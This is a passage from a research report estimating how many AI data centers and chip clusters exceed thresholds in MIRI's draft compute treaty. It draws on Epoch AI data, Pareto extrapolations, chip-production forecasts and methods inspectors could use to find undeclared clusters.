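Manufacturers' specifications suggest that a cooling unit's real capacity could be as low as half the model's prediction or as high as twice it, depending on how the owner runs the unit. The errors found in practice have been smaller. Epoch AI knew the true cooling capacity in two cases, and both predictions were almost exact. In cases where Epoch AI had some other figure for comparison, the model's predictions were between 77% and 118% of that figure. Epoch AI had adjusted the model using the same reference data, however, so these results are weaker evidence of its accuracy. Epoch AI estimates that 80% of its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

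That leaves room for large mistakes. When the researchers first analyzed Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, they mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers, and the model gave 1.5 GW, which was impossible for a building of that size.

An error of a factor of 1.4 matters most for sites near a threshold. In the June table, 11 sites were within that factor of 100,000 H100e, six above and five below. If all six were overestimates, the count of sites above 100,000 would fall from 25 to 19, and if all five were underestimates, it would rise to 30. Errors in opposite directions would normally partly cancel, but Google owns six of the 11 sites, and a mistake about its cooling equipment could shift those six estimates in the same direction.

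A wrong assumption about the chips can distort an estimate even more. For most sites, outsiders don't know which chips are inside, so Epoch AI infers them from the owner and the opening date. For instance, it assumes that a Google site opening in early 2026 has a mix of the two latest TPUs. On November 6, Epoch AI changed its assumed chips for a Huawei site in Wuhu, China, and the estimate dropped from 97,000 to 53,000 H100e, although the estimated power hardly changed.

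The estimate for Alibaba's Zhangbei site depends heavily on which chips it is assumed to use. The June table gave it 130,000 H100e, while the September copy assumes that it runs on Nvidia's much weaker H20s and gives it 32,000. By the September figure, Zhangbei has a quarter of the computing capacity of an Abilene building, even though it has more power (169 MW). Inspectors could therefore use power to find candidate sites, but they would have to check the chips to know whether a site was above a threshold in H100e.

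### What the database misses

Epoch AI calculated its coverage estimate of 46% by comparing the tracked sites with the total from its chip sales data, so any error in that total also affects the estimate.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) covered 13 American sites with about 15% of world capacity in November 2025. The number of sites covered rose to 99 in a year, mostly because researchers documented more of them, many of which already existed. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put coverage at 44% of world capacity in September, with 86 sites. Adding the next 13 sites raised coverage by only two percentage points because the world total was also growing.

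At September's ratio of computing to power, the 99 sites have about 16.5 million H100e. If the database covers 46% of the world's capacity, about 36 million H100e are running worldwide, more than 19 million of them at sites it doesn't include. Those could fill as many as 190 more sites of just over 100,000 H100e, but much of the missing capacity must be at smaller sites. If it were distributed across sites like the tracked capacity, the world would have about 75 sites above 100,000 H100e. The true number is probably somewhat lower, because the researchers mostly look for the largest sites first.

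The data are probably missing few sites above a million H100e. Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center* expresses confidence that the data include most of the record holders since 2024. The count of two is still uncertain because the third, fourth and fifth largest sites are estimated at between 769,000 and 818,000 H100e, and any of them would be above a million if it had been underestimated by a factor of 1.4.

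The count above 10,000 H100e is far less complete. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* gives the threshold for inclusion as roughly 100 MW of IT power at full size, with a lower threshold outside the United States. 10,000 H100e need only about 8 MW with chips like those in Abilene. The database also mostly leaves out data centers that opened before 2024. The table therefore lists only the 59 sites that researchers have documented, and the real total could be several times higher.

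Smaller sites are also harder to measure by satellite. xAI has about 11,500 H100e in Atlanta, in a building it shares with other companies. The outdoor cooling equipment serves all the tenants, so satellite images can't show how much of it xAI uses. The chip numbers are public only because someone submitted them to a local development authority and *Business Insider* reported them.

The data also has geographic gaps. Globaia's *The Build-out* notes that only three of the 86 sites in September were in China, and attributes this to the limits of open sources. Permits are the best evidence of future plans in the United States, but many countries don't publish them. Four Chinese sites in the autumn data total about 214,000 H100e. China had roughly 1.8 million at the end of 2025, including smuggled chips, so most of its capacity is outside these four sites. Epoch AI has information on Chinese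 clusters in its older database, but keeps it private to protect its sources.

Amazon's standard data center has no obvious cooling fans on the outside, yet Epoch AI says it can house tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch expects this design to become less practical as chips draw more power in less space. That is a reasonable expectation for a company that wants to build cheaply, but a government hiding chips from a treaty might accept a less efficient building if it looked like a warehouse.

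### Counts of all data centers

AI sites are a small part of the data center industry. *Compute at Scale* (Pilz and Heim, 2023) estimates the number of data centers of every kind, including those for banking, video and email, with 70% confidence intervals.

| Power capacity | Data centers worldwide, 2023 |
|---|---|
| All sizes, from 0.1 MW | 10,000–30,000 |
| Over 10 MW | 335–1,325 |
| Over 100 MW | 110–225 |

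These numbers are now mainly of historical interest because they date from July 2023, before most of today's large AI sites existed. They were also rough at the time, because the public data behind them covered mostly smaller companies and data centers that rent out space. Technology giants, which publish less, built most of the large data centers. Pilz and Heim put the whole industry's average power consumption at about 45 GW. The 99 sites in Epoch AI's data now probably draw 12 to 16 GW, about a third of that.

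The older count still helps show how many buildings could hide a cluster. Pilz and Heim calculated that a typical new data center of 20 MW could power about 16,000 H100s, although only a small fraction of data centers had large AI clusters. With Blackwell chips, 10 MW of IT power is enough for about 12,000 H100e. So hundreds of buildings already had enough power in 2023 for a cluster above 10,000 H100e, and inspectors looking for undeclared clusters would have to rule out most of those buildings.

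For a newer count of US data centers, *Business Insider* collected diesel generator permits from every state and traced the applicants to their parent companies. Epoch AI also uses this kind of permit. According to Marksblogg's *American Data Centers* (2025), the count produced a list of 1,240 sites. Pilz and Heim thought that about a third of the world's data centers were American, which would be at least 3,300. The difference is probably due to small data centers, many of which may not need a generator permit. A permit list is a good starting point for a national inspectorate, but it doesn't identify which buildings contain AI chips.

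### Buildings, campuses or clusters?

The number of sites also depends on whether a site means a whole campus or a single building. Abilene, the second-largest AI site in the world, has more than a million H100e when counted as one campus. If each building is counted separately, Abilene adds eight sites above 100,000 H100e but none above a million. A treaty that applied a threshold of a million H100e to individual buildings would therefore not cover Abilene.

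The sites around Abilene are equally hard to count. Crusoe is also developing a 900 MW site for Microsoft next to Abilene, and the Shackelford site, 20 km away, has the same chip owner and user as Abilene. Epoch AI counts all three as separate data centers. Its 10 km rule of thumb clearly separates Shackelford from Abilene, but the Microsoft site could be counted separately or as part of Abilene.

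Analysts group the same buildings into sites differently. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* says the research firm SemiAnalysis treats several Google campuses around Omaha, including one across the river in Council Bluffs, Iowa, as a single cluster. Epoch AI lists Omaha, Council Bluffs and nearby Papillion as separate sites. In June, they had about 140,000, 160,000 and 80,000 H100e respectively, so two of them counted as sites above 100,000, but combining all three would give one site of about 380,000.

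Even within one database, the boundaries of a site can change. In June, Epoch AI listed Lake Mariner as a single site used by both Anthropic and the Emirati company G42. By the autumn, it listed Anthropic's part separately from the part used by G42's subsidiary Core42, which raised the number of sites without adding any chips. In April, Epoch AI removed five buildings and a tent from its entry for Meta's Prometheus site after an industry expert explained how Meta was using them.

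Counting clusters is even harder, because companies increasingly train a single model across several campuses. Google's campuses around Omaha could count as one covered cluster under MIRI's draft treaty if the links between them were fast enough, even if they were hundreds of kilometers apart. Satellite images don't show how fast those links are. A register would have to list every building separately, because inspectors visit individual buildings, and record which buildings have fast connections to each other.

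## How many smaller clusters are there?

Nobody has a full count of AI clusters below the largest sites, so any total must be extrapolated from known clusters. For the end of 2025, the extrapolation below gives roughly 5,000 to 40,000 clusters above MIRI's threshold of 16 H100e. That range assumes that small clusters follow the same pattern as large ones, which can't yet be confirmed with data.

### Why nobody has counted them

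Small clusters use too little power to stand out in a satellite search. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) puts the power draw of a server with eight H100s at 10.2 kW. Two of these servers, which together reach MIRI's limit of 16 H100s, draw about as much power as 17 average American homes.

Companies also have little reason to publicize their small clusters, though announcing their largest system may attract investors' attention. Governments and universities are more open, so the small clusters on public lists are mostly research machines. State of AI's *Compute Index*, compiled by an investor, lists 752 of Nvidia's A100 chips at Berzelius in Linköping, Sweden, 440 at Delta in Illinois and 352 at ASPIRE 2A in Singapore. An A100 counts as a little under a third of an H100e, so these sets of chips come to between 110 and 240 H100e each. All three would be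 covered clusters under MIRI's draft, but a private company's cluster with the same hardware probably wouldn't appear on any list.

### The best public dataset

In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) made the most thorough attempt to list clusters of all kinds. They ran automated Google searches covering January 2019 to March 2025 and used a language model to pick out about 2,500 possible clusters from more than 20,000 web pages. They added systems from existing lists, such as the Top500 ranking of supercomputers, and looked up the details of each system by hand.

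Pilz and colleagues excluded 355 of the full dataset's 825 entries: 113 planned systems, 99 that were too small or otherwise out of scope, 92 possible duplicates, 36 that might be spread over several places and 15 that were too doubtful. That left 470 for analysis, of which 389 began operating in 2019 or later.

The systems in the dataset accounted for only 10–20% of the world's AI computing capacity in early 2025, and coverage varies widely by chip type and owner. The dataset includes between 20% and 37% of Nvidia's H100s, but less than 4% of Google's TPUs and about 2% of the chips that Nvidia designed for China. It includes 43% of Meta's H100s and none of the roughly 180,000 that Apple reportedly owned.

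The dataset's minimum size is a bigger problem for estimating the number of small clusters. A system qualifies only if it has at least 1% of the performance of the leading system when it starts operating. In 2019 the leader was Summit, a US government machine with 27,648 of Nvidia's V100 chips, so about 280 V100s were enough. By March 2025 the leader was xAI's Colossus, and the minimum had risen to 2,000 H100e. Colossus had more than 50 times Summit's performance, so the 2019 minimum was equivalent to fewer than 40 H100s. Most of the small clusters in the dataset are therefore old machines that were large for their time, which makes them a poor sample of today's small clusters.

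The data are also aging, because Epoch AI, which maintained the dataset after publication, has retired it in favor of its database of large data centers. The final version for analysis has 482 records, and Epoch AI marks 30 of them as superseded by a later version of the same cluster.

### Extrapolating with a Pareto distribution

Scher and colleagues fill the gap by fitting a Pareto distribution to the sizes in this dataset. A Pareto distribution describes quantities with a few very large values and many small ones, such as personal wealth or city populations. They use it to chart how quickly inspectors could register clusters, starting with the largest. Most chips would be monitored early because they are in a few large clusters, but most clusters would be registered much later.

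The chart's caption doesn't give the fitted exponent or the number of clusters, so the figures below are an illustration with assumed values. The formula for a Pareto distribution is:

N(above x) = K / x^a

N is the number of clusters larger than x, and K sets the overall scale. The exponent, a, determines how fast N rises as x falls. If a is 1, there are ten times as many clusters above 1,000 H100e as above 10,000, but only about three times as many if a is 0.5.

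Epoch AI estimates that about 20 million H100e had been sold by the end of 2025. Suppose that all of them are in clusters of between 16 and 1 million H100e, and that a is 1. The clusters between any two sizes then hold a total of K × ln(larger size ÷ smaller size) H100e. For the whole range, ln(1,000,000 ÷ 16) is 11.04, so K is 20 million ÷ 11.04, or 1.81 million.

The formula then gives 18 clusters above 100,000 H100e. About two of these would exceed the assumed maximum of 1 million, which leaves 16. The same steps give the other rows.

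| Cluster size | Number of clusters | Share of all chips |
|---|---|---|
| Above 100,000 H100e | 16 | 21% |
| Above 10,000 H100e | 180 | 42% |
| Above 1,000 H100e | 1,800 | 63% |
| Above 100 H100e | 18,000 | 83% |
| Above 16 H100e | 110,000 | 100% |

(Illustration with a = 1. Each row includes the clusters in the rows above it.)

In this illustration, fewer than 2% of the clusters hold 63% of the chips. The remaining 111,000 or so clusters average 67 H100e each, or about eight standard servers.

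### Which exponent fits best?

The number of clusters above 16 H100e depends heavily on the exponent. The next table shows the same calculation for four exponents, with the stock and range of sizes unchanged.

| Exponent a | Above 100,000 H100e | Above 10,000 | Above 1,000 | Above 16 | Share of chips in clusters above 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 43 | 180 | 610 | 5,000 | 97% |
| 0.8 | 30 | 220 | 1,400 | 39,000 | 84% |
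| 1 | 16 | 180 | 1,800 | 110,000 | 63% |
| 1.2 | 6 | 100 | 1,600 | 230,000 | 37% |

The number of clusters above 10,000 H100e varies only from 100 to 220 across the exponents considered. Negotiators who set a treaty's threshold at that level could plan for a few hundred clusters without knowing the exponent. At MIRI's threshold, however, the highest count is 46 times the lowest.

The number of large sites already known suggests that a is below 1. In November 2026, about 36 million H100e were running worldwide, and the largest site had 1.475 million. With those inputs, an exponent of 1 gives 29 sites above 100,000 H100e. Epoch AI had already documented at least 34, in a database that covered less than half of the world's capacity. (Comparing sites with clusters is reasonable here because MIRI's draft counts all the chips in one place as a single set.)

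Lower exponents fit better. An exponent of 0.8 gives 52 sites above 100,000 H100e, and 0.5 gives 70. Both counts fall between the 34 known sites and the roughly 75 that would exist if undocumented capacity were distributed like documented capacity. Above a million H100e, 0.8 gives two or three sites and 0.5 gives five. Epoch AI knows of two, which slightly favors 0.8, although a count of two is weak evidence.

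Ownership also points to a lower exponent. If a were 1, clusters below 1,000 H100e would have held 7.5 million H100e at the end of 2025. Everyone outside the five largest owners had only about 5.8 million, so even if all of that were in small clusters, the five largest owners would need to have another 1.7 million there. That is hard to believe, since Pilz and colleagues expect companies of this kind to put thousands of AI chips in the same data center. With an exponent of 0.8, small clusters would have held 3.2 million H100e, which is possible but still more than half of what the other owners had. With an exponent of 0.5, they would have held only about 560,000.

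Pilz and colleagues also expect that the "vast majority" of AI chips are in systems large enough for their dataset. If that means clusters above 2,000 H100e, the dataset's minimum in March 2025, these clusters hold 56% of chips with an exponent of 1, 80% with 0.8 and 96% with 0.5. All this evidence makes an exponent between 0.5 and 0.8 the most plausible, which gives the range of 5,000 to 40,000 clusters.

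### Why the count could still be wrong

Fitting the exponent directly to a list of known sites would give a misleading answer. Epoch AI's November data include at least 34 sites above 100,000 H100e and at least 59 above 10,000. These counts imply an exponent of only 0.24, which is too low because the researchers look for the largest sites first and miss many smaller ones. The data that Scher and colleagues used have a similar bias, since companies mostly announce their biggest systems. The old, small machines in that dataset raise the fitted exponent, and it isn't clear which effect is stronger.

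The evidence above mainly tests the upper part of the curve, where large cloud companies build the clusters. Clusters below 100 H100e probably belong mostly to universities, startups and ordinary businesses that buy a few servers for their own use, and these may not follow the same curve. If these smaller buyers had a million more H100e than the curve predicts, in clusters of 50, there would be 20,000 more clusters. The world's stock would be only 5% larger, a difference too small to notice in estimates based on chip sales.

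Clusters of gaming cards could add to the count. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), 100 high-end gaming cards match the computing power of 33 H100s, so about 48 of them equal 16 H100e. Sales estimates for AI chips exclude gaming cards, so the curve omits any cluster made from them. To verify how people use tens of AI chips, inspectors would also have to be sure that nobody was secretly assembling 100 gaming cards. A treaty could exclude these cards from its definition of AI chips, but then anyone who wanted an undeclared cluster would have an obvious way to build one.

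### A ceiling that needs no curve

A simpler calculation gives an upper limit on the number of clusters outside the five largest owners without assuming a distribution of cluster sizes. The other owners held 29% of the stock at the end of 2025, or about 5.8 million H100e. If they had divided all of it into clusters of 16 H100e, they would have had about 360,000 clusters.

The real number must be far lower, because many of these owners have much larger clusters. Excluding just xAI's two data centers in Memphis reduces the ceiling to about 330,000. The ceiling is still useful for planning because it rules out millions of hidden clusters at this threshold.

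It is only as reliable as the estimate of the stock, and it assumes that the five largest owners report their own chips honestly. Hiding 1% of their capacity would free enough for nearly 9,000 undeclared sets.

### Which methods would find them?

Scher and colleagues rate 11 ways of locating clusters of each size, once for a government searching its own territory and once for other countries checking that the government hasn't missed or hidden any. The table below condenses their ratings, which cover clusters as small as 16 H100e.

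| Method | Government searching at home | Other countries checking |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory reporting by owners | Very useful at all sizes | Very useful at all sizes |
| Sales and supply chain records | Very useful from 1,000 H100e, somewhat below | Very useful at all sizes |
| Inspections | Very useful from 100, somewhat at 16 | Very useful from 100, somewhat at 16 |
| Satellite and aerial images | Very useful from 10,000, somewhat at 1,000 | Very useful from 10,000, somewhat at 1,000 |
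| Monitoring of electricity use | Somewhat useful from 10,000 | Very useful from 10,000 |
| Interviews and human intelligence | Very useful from 100, somewhat at 16 | Somewhat useful at all sizes |
| Storage and compensation for owners | Very useful at 100 and 16, somewhat at 1,000 | Somewhat useful at all sizes |
| Tracking through chip firmware | Somewhat useful at 100 and 16 | Somewhat useful at 100 and 16 |
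| Sting operations | Very useful at 100 and 16 | Not useful |
| Monitoring of the black market | Very useful at 100 and 16, somewhat at 1,000 | Very useful at 10,000 and below |
| Whistleblower programs | Somewhat useful at all sizes | Very useful at all sizes |

The ratings are the judgment of Scher and colleagues, and nobody has tested most of these methods on AI chips. Some of the ratings are also hard to explain. Scher and colleagues rate sales records as only somewhat useful to a government looking for a cluster of 16 H100e in its own country, but very useful to foreign inspectors looking for the same cluster. Both would use the same records, and the government would have more power to follow them up.

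Satellite images and electricity data work best for clusters of at least 10,000 H100e. If the exponent is 0.8, about 220 clusters are that large, and they hold two-thirds of the world's chips. A state could try to disguise a large cluster as another heavy user of power, so Scher and colleagues would also have inspectors check places such as aluminum smelters and desalination plants.

The same exponent gives about 1,200 clusters between 1,000 and 10,000 H100e. Satellites are much less useful at this size, so governments would depend on sales records from chip designers and server makers such as Dell, Supermicro and Lenovo. Investigators could compare a company's purchases with the clusters it had declared. They could also question the technicians who build and maintain data centers, since a cluster this size is hard to install without outside help.

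The other 37,000 clusters would have between 16 and 1,000 H100e. Most would be discovered only if their owners reported them, so MIRI's plan allows up to two years to register the smallest. Honest owners would have little reason to refuse, because they would keep remote access to their chips. The most useful methods for finding unreported clusters resemble ordinary police work, such as posing as buyers or sellers of chips, or watching the repair shops and resellers that handle used ones.

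Sales records are less reliable for clusters of this size because they may not identify the final user, as smuggling into China shows. Firmware, the software built into a chip, could report the chip's location. But current chips don't have this function, and an owner who wanted to hide chips could refuse the update that adds it.

Some chips would be in sets too small to require registration. Under MIRI's treaty notes, published on If Anyone Builds It, the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book, governments would make a "reasonable effort" to monitor sales above 1 H100e, so that nobody can quietly assemble a cluster from loose chips. The notes don't require a register of every such sale, on the assumption that few loose chips will remain once governments have recorded all the covered clusters. That assumption is untested, and whether it holds depends on how well governments find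 the small clusters.

A government that hides its own clusters is harder to catch, because foreign inspectors can't run sting operations on its territory or fully trust its reports. Whistleblowers therefore matter more. One or two people might be enough to run a single set of 16 H100e, but a state would need dozens of sets to quickly reach the level of training MIRI would ban. Each additional set would mean more purchases to conceal and probably more people who could report the project.

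## How fast do the counts grow while chips are still being made?

Epoch AI estimates that the AI computing capacity chipmakers sell each quarter has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022 (90% confidence interval: 2.7 to 4.1), doubling every seven months. It estimates that growth has been slower since 2024, at 2.5-fold a year, which is a doubling about every nine months.

The two rates differ mainly because the longer period includes the surge of 2023. Nvidia and Google together sold about 117,000 H100e in the first quarter of that year and 693,000 a year later, nearly six times as much. From early 2024 to the end of 2025, quarterly sales by all five large makers rose from about 0.92 million to 4.5 million H100e, or 2.5-fold a year. Records for AMD, Amazon and Huawei start later, which also raises the longer-term rate a little. Epoch AI considers this effect minimal and says these makers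 accounted for less than 10% of production at the time, but in its January table they account for about a quarter of the capacity sold in the first quarter of 2024.

The slower rate is the better guide to the near future. If it holds throughout 2026, makers will sell about 33 million H100e that year, and the stock will reach about 53 million by the end of December, 2.7 times the 20 million of a year earlier.

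### Faster chips and more chips

The number of chips a register must list grows more slowly than the computing power a cap limits. Performance per chip has risen about 1.6-fold a year since 2015, according to Epoch AI. Dividing the 3.3-fold annual growth in computing power by 1.6 gives about 2.1, so the number of chips sold should have roughly doubled each year. In the leading clusters, Pilz and colleagues found that the number of chips and the performance per chip each grew 1.6-fold a year from 2019 to 2025.

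Recent sales show a different split. These totals come from adding up the January table, before Epoch AI's later cut to the Trainium estimate:

| Quarter | Chips sold | Capacity sold | Average per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March 2024 | 1.75 million | 0.92 million H100e | 0.53 H100e |
| October–December 2024 | 2.48 million | 1.90 million H100e | 0.77 H100e |
| July–September 2025 | 2.70 million | 3.89 million H100e | 1.44 H100e |

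Over the last nine months of this period, quarterly capacity doubled while the number of chips rose only 9%. Nvidia was replacing the H100 with Blackwell chips, and Google was replacing a TPU rated at 0.2 H100e with one rated at 0.93. Over the full 18 months, the number of chips grew about 1.3-fold a year and the average capacity per chip nearly doubled each year. Excluding Amazon, whose figures are the least certain, gives almost the same result.

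Such a jump depends on new chip generations and won't happen every year, so 1.6-fold a year is still a sensible long-run rate for growth in chip speed. If total capacity keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, the number of chips sold would also grow about 1.6-fold a year.

### What faster chips do to a fixed threshold

Two standard servers, each with eight H100s, have exactly 16 H100e in total, the most a cluster could have without being declared under MIRI's draft. One server with eight of Nvidia's B200s has about 20 H100e, so it would count as a covered cluster on its own.

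The specifications support this, since the server would exceed the threshold if a B200 were more than 2 times as fast as an H100, and the ratio is about 2.5 in both 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI rates a B200 at 2.53 H100e, which corresponds to about 5 × 10^15 8-bit operations per second. For 16-bit arithmetic, which MIRI's draft uses, *Compute Forecast* (Dean 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of rapid AI progress, gives 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second for the B200 and 10^15 for the H100.

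The price of a covered cluster is falling too. At the average prices in Epoch AI's table, 16 H100s cost $400,000 without the rest of the server, while seven B200s cost about $260,000 and provide nearly 18 H100e. Dean expected Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, to be about six times as fast as the H100, so three chips would be enough. If the best chips keep improving by a factor of 1.6 a year from the B200's level in 2024, a single chip will exceed 16 H100e around 2028.

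Replacing old chips with faster ones increases the number of covered clusters even when nobody builds a new one. If clusters' computing power follows a Pareto distribution with exponent a, making every cluster s times as powerful multiplies the number above a fixed threshold by s^a. The plausible range for a is 0.5 to 0.8, so if all owners replaced their H100s with the same number of B200s, the number of covered clusters would rise 1.6-fold to 2.1-fold.

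MIRI's draft would slow this growth by restricting the design of faster or more efficient AI chips and advances in chip manufacturing. Most of the remaining growth would come from chips designed before the agreement starts.

### Bigger sites or more of them?

The computing capacity of the largest AI site has grown about as fast as total sales. It rose from about 80,000 H100e in August 2024 to 760,000 in May 2026. Epoch AI estimates from the record holders that it grows 3.3-fold a year, with a range of 2.3 to 5.1 in simulations that allowed for errors in the data. Colossus 2, now at 1.475 million H100e, is close to the trend.

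The record has grown more slowly when measured by electric power, at 2.3-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. More efficient chips explain the difference. Leading chips do about 40% more computation per watt each year, so 2.3-fold growth in power gives about 3.2-fold growth in computation (2.3 × 1.4).

It is harder to tell whether new capacity goes mostly into new sites or existing ones, because Epoch AI keeps adding older sites to its database. Following one fixed list of sites through time avoids this problem. The June 2026 list gives dated capacities for 56 sites:

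| | End of 2025 | June 11, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sites with chips running | 29 | 39 |
| Sites above 100,000 H100e | 11 | 25 |
| Total capacity | 3.8 million H100e | 7.7 million H100e |
| Average per running site | 130,000 H100e | 200,000 H100e |

Capacity doubled in less than six months, and about two-thirds of the increase came from sites that were already running. Of the 14 sites that newly passed 100,000 H100e, nine had been running at a smaller size and five had opened since the start of the year. Google's site in Pryor, Oklahoma, grew from 18,000 to 310,000 H100e.

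This list favors large sites, so it probably misses many small new ones. Still, it suggests that the number of large sites to inspect would grow much more slowly than the computing power inside them. The number of sites above a fixed threshold would grow faster, because existing sites cross it as they expand.

That pattern could change if builders hit limits on the size of a single site. The three record-setting sites projected for 2028 would each have only about half the power the trend predicts. A separate fit that includes these projections shows growth slowing to 1.5-fold a year from now on, which Epoch AI calls weak evidence of a slowdown. If single sites grew that slowly while chip production continued at its current pace, companies would have to open more sites.

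### What limits production?

Chip production can grow only as fast as its slowest step, and in late 2025 that step was perhaps high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory next to the processor. Epoch AI estimates that quarterly sales of this memory rose from $2.5 billion in early 2024 to $11.2 billion at the end of 2025. Higher prices may account for part of that increase.

Advanced packaging, the step that joins the processor to its memory, also limits chip production. TSMC does most of this work, and analysts estimate its capacity in silicon wafers per month. The midpoints of their year-end ranges are 14,500 for 2023, 37,500 for 2024, 70,000 for 2025 and 100,000 for 2026. By these estimates, annual growth slows from 2.6-fold to 1.9-fold to 1.4-fold.

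Those figures still allow this year's assumed growth in computing power. Average packaging capacity in 2026 is about 1.6 times the 2025 average, and with chips 1.6 times as fast, that gives 2.5-fold growth. The match is rough because faster chips also tend to be larger, so fewer fit on a wafer. If TSMC added another 30,000 wafers a month in 2027, the same calculation would give about 2.2-fold growth.

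Electricity limits how many chips can run, but factories could keep making chips during a power shortage, so the number of idle chips would grow.

Dean used similar evidence in April 2025 to forecast a stock of 100 million H100e by the end of 2027. The forecast assumed that chipmakers would produce 1.65 times as much chip area each year and get 1.35 times as much computing power from the same area. (Epoch AI's 1.6 is higher than 1.35 because it measures whole chips, which have also become larger.)

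| End of year | Dean's forecast | Record so far |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 18 million H100e | about 20 million |
| 2026 | 40 million H100e | about 53 million, if the trend held |
| 2027 | 100 million H100e | – |

So far, growth has been faster than forecast. At 2.5-fold growth, the stock would pass 100 million H100e in the third quarter of 2027. Even if production stayed at about 11 million H100e a quarter, its estimated level for the last quarter of 2026, the stock would reach 98 million by the end of 2027. Dean may still be right that growth in chip output will slow to about 1.25-fold a year once AI chips take up a large share of TSMC's advanced production lines.

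### How long do chips last?

The number of chips in existence also depends on how quickly old ones wear out or are scrapped, and there is little evidence on this. Epoch AI says that AI hardware generally lasts several years, though the exact figures are disputed, and that many chips sold in 2023 or earlier are probably still in service. Scher and colleagues put the usual life cycle at "only a few years".

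The best data on chip lifespan cover how long chips stay useful for frontier training. In a March 2025 analysis, Epoch AI measured the time from a leading chip's release to the publication of the last frontier model trained on it. The median was 3.9 years, and individual designs ranged from 2.3 to 4.5 years. But a company that stops training frontier models on a chip can still use it for inference or sell it, so these figures reflect when better chips arrive. A working chip could last considerably longer.

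A cap might lengthen chips' working lives. Companies replace working chips because newer ones do more computation per dollar and per watt, so they would have less reason to replace them if chip designs stopped improving. MIRI's draft also treats broken and surplus chips as working ones until the monitoring body certifies their destruction. Chips could therefore leave a register far more slowly than owners stop using them.

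### Five years of stock and flow

One equation combines production and retirement:

next year's stock = this year's stock × (1 − retirement rate) + next year's production

The table starts with 53 million H100e at the end of 2026 and assumes that 20% of the stock retires each year, an average life of five years. Production in 2026 was about 33 million H100e. The second column continues the current trend. The third uses growth of 1.7-fold, which combines Dean's slower rate for chip output with the 1.35-fold yearly gain in efficiency.

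| End of year | Production grows 2.5-fold a year | Production grows 1.7-fold a year | Production stays at 33 million | Production stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 53 million | 53 million | 53 million | 53 million |
| 2027 | 125 million | 99 million | 75 million | 42 million |
| 2028 | 306 million | 174 million | 93 million | 34 million |
| 2029 | 761 million | 301 million | 108 million | 27 million |
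| 2030 | 1.9 billion | 517 million | 119 million | 22 million |
| 2031 | 4.7 billion | 880 million | 128 million | 17 million |

(Stock in H100e. These are illustrations, and only the 2025 stock behind the starting figure is an estimate from sales.)

Growth of 2.5-fold a year is hard to believe for all five years. Even if chips kept becoming 40% more efficient each year, 4.7 billion H100e would need roughly 600 gigawatts, nearly half of total US generating capacity that Dean projects for 2027. The growth rate in the slower column is more plausible for the later years, and it would still bring the stock to almost 17 times today's.

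If production stayed at its 2026 level of 33 million H100e a year, the stock would still more than double by 2031, then level off near 165 million, where retirements would equal production. To hold the stock at 53 million, makers would have to cut output to about 10.6 million H100e a year, a third of the 2026 level. MIRI's draft would allow limits of this kind, with enough production to replace aging chips and expand modestly for approved uses.

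Such a limit should be set in H100e. If owners could replace each retired A100 with one B200, the number of chips would stay the same but their computing power would rise eightfold.

The retirement rate has little effect on the stock while production is growing fast. With 10% of chips retiring each year instead of 20%, the 2031 stock in the fastest case would be only 6% larger. The rate would matter much more if production stopped, when the 2031 stock would be 31 million H100e at 10% and 13 million at 25%. All these calculations apply the same rate to every chip. Since most of today's chips are less than two years old, the real stock would probably fall more slowly at first and faster later.

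### Counting at the factory

New chips are easier to count than old ones because nearly all of them pass through a few buildings. Scher and colleagues note that most AI chips are made with versions of one TSMC process, which probably runs in only two or three plants. They would start by monitoring memory production, processor fabrication, packaging, testing and server assembly. Inspectors would track each chip until it is installed in a declared cluster, and production would halt at any plant where they couldn't do this.

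Scher and colleagues cite the 1987 US-Soviet treaty on intermediate-range missiles as a precedent. For 13 years, inspectors could watch the gates of former missile plants, weigh departing vehicles and in some cases x-ray them. A chip is much smaller than a missile, and its function isn't obvious from the outside. But current AI chips have unusually large amounts of high-bandwidth memory and special circuits for multiplying matrices, so inspectors with access to the plant could tell them apart from phone chips.

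Makers sold about 2.7 million chips in the third quarter of 2025, or roughly 29,000 a day, a large volume but one that an automated register could handle. Registering chips at packaging would also give inspectors early notice, since Epoch AI assumes that a chip enters packaging about eight weeks before its sale.

A factory count would include unsold chips, which estimates based on revenue miss. Reuters reported that Nvidia had about 700,000 unsold H200s at the end of 2025, probably intended for Chinese customers. They equal about 700,000 H100e, enough for 700 clusters of 1,000 H100e each.

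Huawei's separate manufacturing chain would need its own inspectors, and China would have to admit them. Other countries could also build new plants, so the draft controls sales of chipmaking equipment more strictly than sales of chips. A shipment of chips adds to a country's capacity for a few years, while a factory can keep adding to it for much longer.

### Do the old chips still matter?

Since new chips are easier to count and will soon outnumber the old ones, a treaty could register only new production and let the existing stock wear out. Today's 53 million H100e would shrink to about 17 million by 2031. Those 17 million would be 2% of the total if production grew 1.7-fold a year, and less than 0.5% if it grew 2.5-fold.

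Scher and colleagues accept that new chips could come to dominate the total, but argue that the risk depends on "the absolute number of unmonitored chips". Suppose owners kept 1% of today's stock off the register. If 20% of those chips were retired each year, about 174,000 H100e would remain after five years, enough for 174 clusters of 1,000 H100e, each large enough to break MIRI's proposed training ban. That number would be the same whether the world then had 17 million H100e or 4.7 billion.

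This reply is convincing for a cap, because a cap fixes the amount of training that counts as dangerous. Declared developers stop growing, while better training methods would make hidden chips more useful over time. The reply would be weaker for a treaty that only monitored training and let declared developers keep growing. Hidden clusters would then fall further behind the declared ones, which might make them less of a threat.

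The objection has some force as a point about priorities. If 1% of new chips also escaped registration, production in 2027 alone would add about 825,000 undeclared H100e at the current growth rate, compared with 530,000 from the entire existing stock. A monitoring body with few staff should therefore secure the factories first, but it would still have to look for the old chips.

Scher and colleagues doubt that voluntary declarations would be enough, since the United States and China would each suspect the other of hiding chips. Investigators would also have to search for undeclared chips.

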